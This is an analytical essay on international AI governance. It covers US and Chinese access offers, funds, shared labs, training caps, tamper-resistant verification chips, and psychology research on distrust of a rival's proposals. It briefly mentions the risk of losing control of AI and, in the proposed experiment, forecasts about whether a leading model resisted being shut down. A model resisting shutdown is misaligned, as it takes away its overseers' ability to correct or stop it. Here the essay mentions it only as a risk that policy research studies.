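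The offer may not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on their most advanced models, though laboratory leaders in Shanghai said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing theirs. If China imposed such controls, it would be restricting access to AI, as it accuses the United States of doing.

The American counterpart is narrower. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Remote access would let a partner's hospitals and banks use a strong model while the American owner kept the model itself, which limits the risk of it spreading. But the United States would presumably decide who was trusted, and the countries it left out would have a new reason for suspicion.

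Neither offer includes the chips that Chinese developers want. Several told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories short of it test less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving but plausible. Giving them computing time restricted to safety tests would address this concern at much less risk than selling them the chips.

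### A fund and a shared laboratory

The closest AI equivalent to the ozone fund is the Global Fund for AI proposed by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. It would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in poorer countries. More than 20 governments have nominated centres for a related training network, according to Graylin and colleagues. In July the fund was still a recommendation to the General Assembly.

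Such a fund would reduce what a poor country loses by falling behind, but it would not buy restraint unless recipients accepted limits in exchange. That may not matter for Kenya, which has no frontier laboratory to restrain, but it does for China, which would more likely pay into the fund than receive from it.

The ozone fund's method would also be hard to copy. Its committee could compare the cost of a refrigerator with and without CFCs, but nobody can say what it costs India to go without an AI system that does not yet exist. Governments would have to negotiate based on a guess. Guterres also needs others to pay, and the climate promises give poorer countries little reason to expect that they will.

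People who propose a joint laboratory usually have in mind CERN, the physics centre near Geneva whose member states share its equipment. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced large computing centres for European researchers and companies and compared the plan to CERN. This is a real government offer, but it is mainly for Europeans, who are themselves behind in AI.

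A laboratory that also admitted Americans, Chinese and Indians would do more to answer the accusation. No single country would own its results, and scientists from lagging states could see for themselves how its models behaved, which would help them judge whether the danger is invented or exaggerated. But the laboratory would have the same problem as Atoms for Peace. It would teach every member how to build dangerous systems if it worked at the frontier, but the leader would give up little by joining if it didn't.

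### A say over the limits

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Countries would agree on a set of tests and accept one another's results. This would answer Li Yuhua's fear that American industry standards will become the template for everyone. Chinese and Indian laboratories could also run the tests on their own models, which would help them check whether the warnings are exaggerated.

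The main objection is that the countries may want to test for different things. Graylin found that Chinese regulators still care most about political content, and that loss of control is largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. A shared standard could give international approval to Chinese censorship. Triolo, a co-author who attended the same conference, is more hopeful and calls Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. They agree that a community of Chinese safety researchers exists, but Graylin expects countries to find it easier to cooperate on preventing biological, chemical and cyber attacks than on preventing loss of control.

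Governments would also have to decide who votes. The ozone fund requires a majority in each group, which stops either side from dictating to the other. This worked for sharing out money, where delay harmed both sides a little. Under the same rule, either group might be able to block a committee that had to lower a limit quickly after an AI accident.

### Limits that bind the leader

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would then halt frontier development until researchers could show that it was safe to continue, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of present trends. Finke proposes the milder cap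 on training described earlier, and assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign it.

American companies would have the most to lose under either plan, because they are closest to what it forbids. If the US government accepted one, it would show its sincerity far more convincingly than by paying into a fund. It would also weaken the charge that those who warn of danger profit from the remedy. But Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. The delay would be hardest on countries that have benefited little so far.

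The notice period for withdrawal in Finke's plan will look different from Brazil than from Washington. He chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He wants the signatories to have time to stay ahead if, for example, an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. So the cap treats the United States and China equally but could still protect both from everyone else. He does expect the signatories to press other countries to join, and those that joined could train up to the same limit.

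### Verification

A limit on the leader is worth little to a rival that cannot check it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a case that shows or resists tampering. The processor could prove what the chip had been used for and, in some versions, block forbidden work. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report, but Britain has not offered such a system to anyone.

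Rivals would not trust a processor that one of them had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the result as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one chip in a thousand and 1,000 had been altered, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip. A cheat who needed only a few altered chips, for instance to steal a single model, would probably escape this check, so the plan also relies on guarded factories and intelligence agencies.

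This would partly answer the Fudan analysts' objection that nobody can verify a pause. But millions of existing chips lack the processor, and whoever writes its rules could use them to restrain a rival. Chinese officials already worry about this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building any. Even if the processor worked perfectly and showed that a country was keeping to the limit, it would not show that the limit was needed.

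### What Beijing asks for

In 1989 China asked the rich countries for a fund, which they could provide without adding to the danger. The requests Graylin heard in Shanghai were different. The most frequent was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Others were for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and for joint investment in AI in poorer countries. In return, Beijing signalled that it would push its companies to compete less ruthlessly abroad.

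Sceptics answer that Washington would be handing over real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin suggests a trial in which the United States conditionally removes a few companies that make nothing sensitive, and puts them back if China does not keep its side of the deal. He compares this to the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which the American and Soviet navies followed while remaining enemies.

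A trial of this kind would also show whether Chinese officials still called American warnings a trick once their companies were off the list, which would help to tell whether they believe it or say it to bargain. Many of the people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and one small concession would not remove that doubt.

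## Experiments and surveys on distrust of a rival's proposals

The people in Shanghai who doubted that the United States would keep its word on AI may have judged the American record correctly, or they may have distrusted the offer because Americans were making it. A real negotiation can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can rerun it with another country making the same offer. Psychologists test the effect of the source by showing people identical proposals attributed to different parties.

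### One disarmament plan, three authors

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. In 1986, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues at Stanford University described a nuclear disarmament plan to pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area. The superpowers would halve their long-range weapons at once, then eliminate all their nuclear weapons over about fifteen years. The plan was Mikhail Gorbachev's, but the researchers told only some people so. They told others that it was President Reagan's, and the rest that it came from neutral analysts.

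When people believed the plan was Reagan's, 90% said it would favour the United States or treat both sides equally. The figure was 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev. Since the analysts' figure was close to Reagan's, most of the difference came from distrust of the opponent and little from loyalty to the home side. If people in lagging states react to AI proposals the same way, a neutral author would persuade them nearly as well as one of their own. But the figures are hard to check, because the full study remained unpublished and Ross gave them in a 1995 book chapter.

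Ross's group found something similar among Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. The university was considering two compromises, a quick but partial sale and a complete but delayed one. Students who heard that it was about to adopt one of them tended to call the other the bigger concession. Both plans came from the university, so an offer can apparently lose value just because the other side is ready to make it. This could be another reason Chinese companies ordered few H200 chips once Washington was willing to sell them.

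In the first of three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by Israelis lower when they thought Palestinians had written it than when they thought their own government had. In the second, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel read a Palestinian plan, and both groups rated it lower when they thought it came from the other side.

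The second study also showed that nationality is not the most important factor. Israel had a dovish government at the time, and Jewish hawks, unlike Jewish doves, thought a proposal attributed to that government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians. The hawks reacted to their own government's proposal somewhat as they would to an opponent's, much as Sacks and other Americans reacted to Amodei's plan.

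In the third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret the terms of a plan differently depending on who they think wrote it. This matters for AI because the terms of proposals are usually vague. "Independent verification" may sound like a safeguard when a UN panel proposes it and like espionage when a rival does. An opponent's reaction to a plan can also matter. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read about a concession from their own side, and their opinion of it depended on whether the report said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it.

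The distrust may have been reasonable. A rival's proposal deserves more suspicion than a neutral party's, for the same reason that a rival's warning does. A pedestrian in 1986 who knew little about missiles could reasonably think that Gorbachev would not offer a plan that was bad for Moscow, and that the details might hide an advantage. The fall from 80% to 44% could be partly bias and partly good sense, but the experiment can't measure how much each contributed.

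The disarmament plan also set the same terms for both sides. Amodei's plan did not, and he wrote that he wanted to widen the American lead, so a Chinese reader could dislike it without being biased. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which named no country, would be a better test of bias. If Chinese readers disliked it as much as Amodei's plan, they would probably be reacting to who signed it.

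### Taking a side before or after reading the facts

Bargaining researchers have come closer to separating posture from motivated belief, which is sincere but convenient. They used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Two students, one playing each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony and had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the real judge's award applied, but they did not know that it was $30,560. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus if the guess was within $5,000.

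In the early versions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants', and pairs whose guesses about the judge differed more were less likely to settle. But the guesses might not have caused the failures to settle, because stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, varied when participants learned which side they were on. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some participants learned their side before they read the case. The others read the case, guessed the award and said what settlement would be fair before learning their side, just before bargaining. About 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their sides first, compared with 6% when they learned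 them afterwards.

Bluffing can't easily explain why the two groups failed at different rates, because everybody knew their role by the time they bargained and so had the same reason to bluff. The role also told them nothing about the judge, since the researchers had assigned it and both sides had the same documents. The groups differed only in whether people already had a side while they were making sense of the evidence. The bonus is also evidence against bluffing, since a plaintiff who was only bluffing would make an honest guess and save the exaggeration for the negotiation. According to Autor, once the analysis accounts for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were, when people learned their roles no longer seems to matter.

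Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that self-serving bias arises because people evaluate information selectively. This uneven scrutiny is a sign of motivated belief. Participants remembered more of the arguments for their own side and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger.

The failures to settle make little financial sense. Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award $40,000 and the defendant expects to pay $20,000. Going to the judge costs each side $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff expects to end up with $15,000 and the defendant expects to pay $45,000 in total. Any early settlement between those figures would be better for both, even by their own mistaken forecasts. Some pairs were no doubt holding out for a better price. But Loewenstein also told Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people will often take a loss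 to avoid a payoff they consider unfair. A lagging state could turn down an AI agreement that would leave it better off because it had convinced itself that a fair one would give it more.

Officials who read about AI danger nearly always know which side they are on before they start. A Chinese adviser reading a report on recursive self-improvement already knows that China is behind and that a slowdown might keep it behind, while an American executive reading it knows that a slowdown might suit a company in the lead. In the experiments, both plaintiffs and defendants showed the bias. If it shapes Chinese beliefs about American motives, it probably also shapes Amodei's belief that the world would be safer with a longer American lead.

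The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. They still call the replication successful, partly because the tendency to weigh legal arguments in one's own favour accounted for all of the difference they found. The mechanism therefore has some support, but the original result of 28% against 6% probably overstates the effect.

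### Whether people can correct for it

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They had 98 business students bargain in pairs over the same case and asked half of them to write down the weaknesses of their own side first. Only one of those 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, against nine of the other 26 (35%). The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700. With so few pairs, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

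Simply telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponent to have it and thought they were immune. The argument over AI often looks similar, with each side attributing the other's views to self-interest and its own to the evidence.

Later work on the exercise has been less encouraging. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave a similar case to 468 students at twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the court's decision less biased but did not correct their views of what settlement would be fair. If that carries over to AI, a joint study of the evidence could bring two governments closer on how likely a catastrophe is without bringing them closer on who should slow down.

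### Students, professionals and governments

One objection is that results from students may not apply to ministers and diplomats, who have experience, staff and careers to protect. A student in a half-hour exercise knows little law and has only a few dollars or a course grade at stake.

Experience does not seem to reduce the bias much. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which lawyers and clients often rejected settlement offers that were better than what they later got in court. Lawyers with more years of practice made this mistake just as often. Higher stakes may not reduce the bias either. In an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, participants playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling, but their predictions still favoured their own side. This is further evidence that the bias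 is not just posturing, because €100 gives a student a good reason to answer honestly. Among practising lawyers working on real cases, even listing the weaknesses of their own case did not reduce the bias, possibly because they had more invested in the outcome.

Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague also surveyed Pennsylvania's school board presidents and teachers' union heads, who negotiate teachers' pay, asking which nearby districts were comparable to their own. Union heads tended to name districts that paid better, and strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed most. But as Autor points out, this was not an experiment, and the answers may have been strategic. A union head could name better-paying districts in a survey, as in a negotiation, to support a case for higher pay.

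Spamann (2024) relays another problem with evidence from professionals: lawyers partly choose whom to represent, so a lawyer who believes in a client's case may have taken it for that reason. Officials choose their work too. Someone deeply suspicious of Washington may be more likely to seek a post on American affairs in Beijing, and in that case the job did not create the suspicion. Studies of foreign ministers can't rule this out, because ministers aren't randomly assigned to their posts.

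The best general answer to the objection comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who in 2022 compared how political elites and ordinary people had responded to 162 treatments in earlier experiments. The two groups usually responded similarly. That is a reason to take the student experiments seriously, though few of those treatments resembled a negotiation over a technology that could decide who leads the world.

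Findings about individuals are harder to apply to states. A committee can average out its members' unrelated errors, but not an error they all share because they work for the same side. However, agencies within a government have different interests. China's chemical ministry and its ministry for refrigerator makers tended to favor opposite positions on the ozone treaty, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. Bias in individual officials therefore probably matters most where every agency gains from the same belief. Beijing's suspicion of American chip controls may be an example.

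### Fairness rules and the people who negotiate them

People can usually find an accepted principle of fairness that favours them. In an experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, people learned that someone who had worked seven hours earned $25 and had to say what a person who had worked ten hours should get. They said $35.24 on average if they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 if the other person had. Both answers fall between equal pay per person ($25) and equal hourly pay ($35.71), but people leaned towards the rule that favoured them.

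Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, found that an unequal past between bargaining partners can trigger self-serving beliefs about what is fair later. In an experiment by Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, people bargained while a simulated strike cost both sides money, and pairs with more biased ideas of fairness took longer to settle. The AI dispute also has an unequal past, since American companies reached the frontier without the limits that some of them now propose.

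In 2010 Andreas Lange and three colleagues published a worldwide survey that asked people involved in climate policy, including negotiators, which fairness rules each country or region supported and why. The respondents thought countries mostly supported the rules that would cost them least. They more often credited good reasons, such as a real concern for fairness, to their own region and to any region that supported the rule they personally favoured.

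The suspicion in that survey was therefore partly accurate, because costs did explain much of which rules people associated with each country. It was also lopsided, because people noticed self-interest more readily in other countries than in their own. Both could easily be true of Chinese critics of American AI companies, and of the companies themselves. In a later survey, Martin Kesternich and colleagues asked people in the climate talks to weight several rules instead of choosing one, and also found some leaning towards national interest.

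Self-interest also influences what the general public considers fair, but does not fully determine it. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked people in the United States and China how countries should share the cost of cutting carbon dioxide, and people in each country tended to favour rules that put less of the cost on their own country. When some of the same researchers asked Swedes, the most popular rule was equal emissions per person, which was not the cheapest for Sweden. Naming the countries instead of labelling them with letters made the Swedes' preferences stronger but did not change their order.

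### What surveys have asked about AI

No published experiment appears to have varied who proposes an AI agreement, or who issues a warning, while keeping the words the same, though a few come close. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention human extinction. But the passages differed in argument and style as well as author, so a difference in readers' reactions would be weak evidence of whom they trusted. All the authors were also Western.

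An earlier American experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), varied the arguments people read about an AI arms race between the United States and China, not who made them. Most of the arguments hardly changed readers' preferences, but one about the dangers of such a race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in several countries to choose between possible AI regulations. Respondents in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Distrust of rules that Americans might write could explain the Chinese preference, but so could confidence in China's government. Across the countries, people who thought AI riskier cared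 more about safety and less about innovation, so if distrust of those giving the warnings makes the risk seem smaller, people may also care less about safety.

*CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 90.1% of respondents to a poll by CGTN, a Chinese state television network, thought American talk of a threat from Chinese AI models was really about control of the AI industry, not safety. The 4,717 respondents chose to answer on CGTN's own platforms in English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, so they represent CGTN's foreign audience at most. The question concerned American restrictions on Chinese models, not warnings of catastrophe.

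A Jamestown Foundation survey of students at elite Chinese universities is better evidence, though it doesn't measure motives either. About 43% of the students opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, as proposed in the 2023 open letter that Musk signed, and 35% supported it. When YouGov asked Americans about such a pause, around 60% were in favour. Students at top universities may expect to work in AI, which could explain much of the gap without any distrust of Americans.

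Chinese journalists have been more receptive to Western warnings than Global Times would suggest. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined over 60 pieces in mainland Chinese media about four Western essays, one of them by Amodei. The summaries usually treated the warnings as urgent and credible, but they often left out sensitive subjects such as rivalry with the United States, so Chinese readers may not have seen the passages most likely to make them suspicious. If so, the coverage suggests that an American name alone does not discredit a warning in China.

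Americans are also divided over whether it is acceptable to slow down on AI and perhaps fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports this split from a Politico poll in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many of them may not think the United States is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people said China was more advanced as said the United States was. An American who believes China is ahead could see a call to slow down much as a Chinese critic does, as a plan to keep their own country behind.

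### The missing experiment

Researchers could run the missing experiment by giving participants in China, India, Brazil and Kenya the same page of text. It would warn that AI systems may soon improve themselves beyond human control and propose a limit on training, with inspections. The researchers would tell some participants that the author was an American AI executive, and others that it was the US government, the UN's scientific panel or scientists from their own country.

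The study would have to separate the claims in the accusation by asking participants how likely the danger is, whether the limit is fair to their country, whether their government should sign, and what the author wants. If an American name on the proposal lowered only the fairness rating, people would be objecting to the limit, but if it also lowered their estimate of the danger, they would be discounting the warning too.

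Babcock and colleagues' timing method could then help to separate bias from sensible caution. Half the participants would learn the author before reading the page, and half after reading it but before answering. Both halves would have the same information when they answered, so careful reasoners should reach the same view either way. If those who knew the author from the start were more hostile, that would suggest the name had affected how they read the page, though a small difference would prove little because first impressions can stick for other reasons. To detect posturing, the researchers could pay some participants for accurate forecasts, such as whether outside evaluators will report within a year that a leading model resisted being shut down.

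| Result | Posture | Reasonable inference | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ratings under an American name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bigger drop when people learn the author first | No | No | Yes |
| A smaller drop in forecasts when accuracy earns money | Yes | No | Hardly |

Another version of the experiment would suit China. The experts Qi interviewed saw containment both in American calls to slow down and in American refusals to do so. Half the Chinese participants could read an American official's call to slow down, and the other half an American official's refusal. If both groups were equally sure that the aim was to contain China, their suspicion would not depend on what the official had proposed.

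The public version would need about 390 people for each author, or some 1,550 for all four, to reliably detect a drop in support from 50% to 40%. Comparing the two reading orders would take more. Officials are harder to recruit, but *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey that asked such people about losing control of advanced AI, among other things. An experiment with 111 participants and two authors could reliably detect a gap of about 26 percentage points. Support for the disarmament plan was 36 points lower under Gorbachev's name than under the neutral analysts', so a survey of that size could show whether American AI proposals now meet distrust on the scale of the Cold War.
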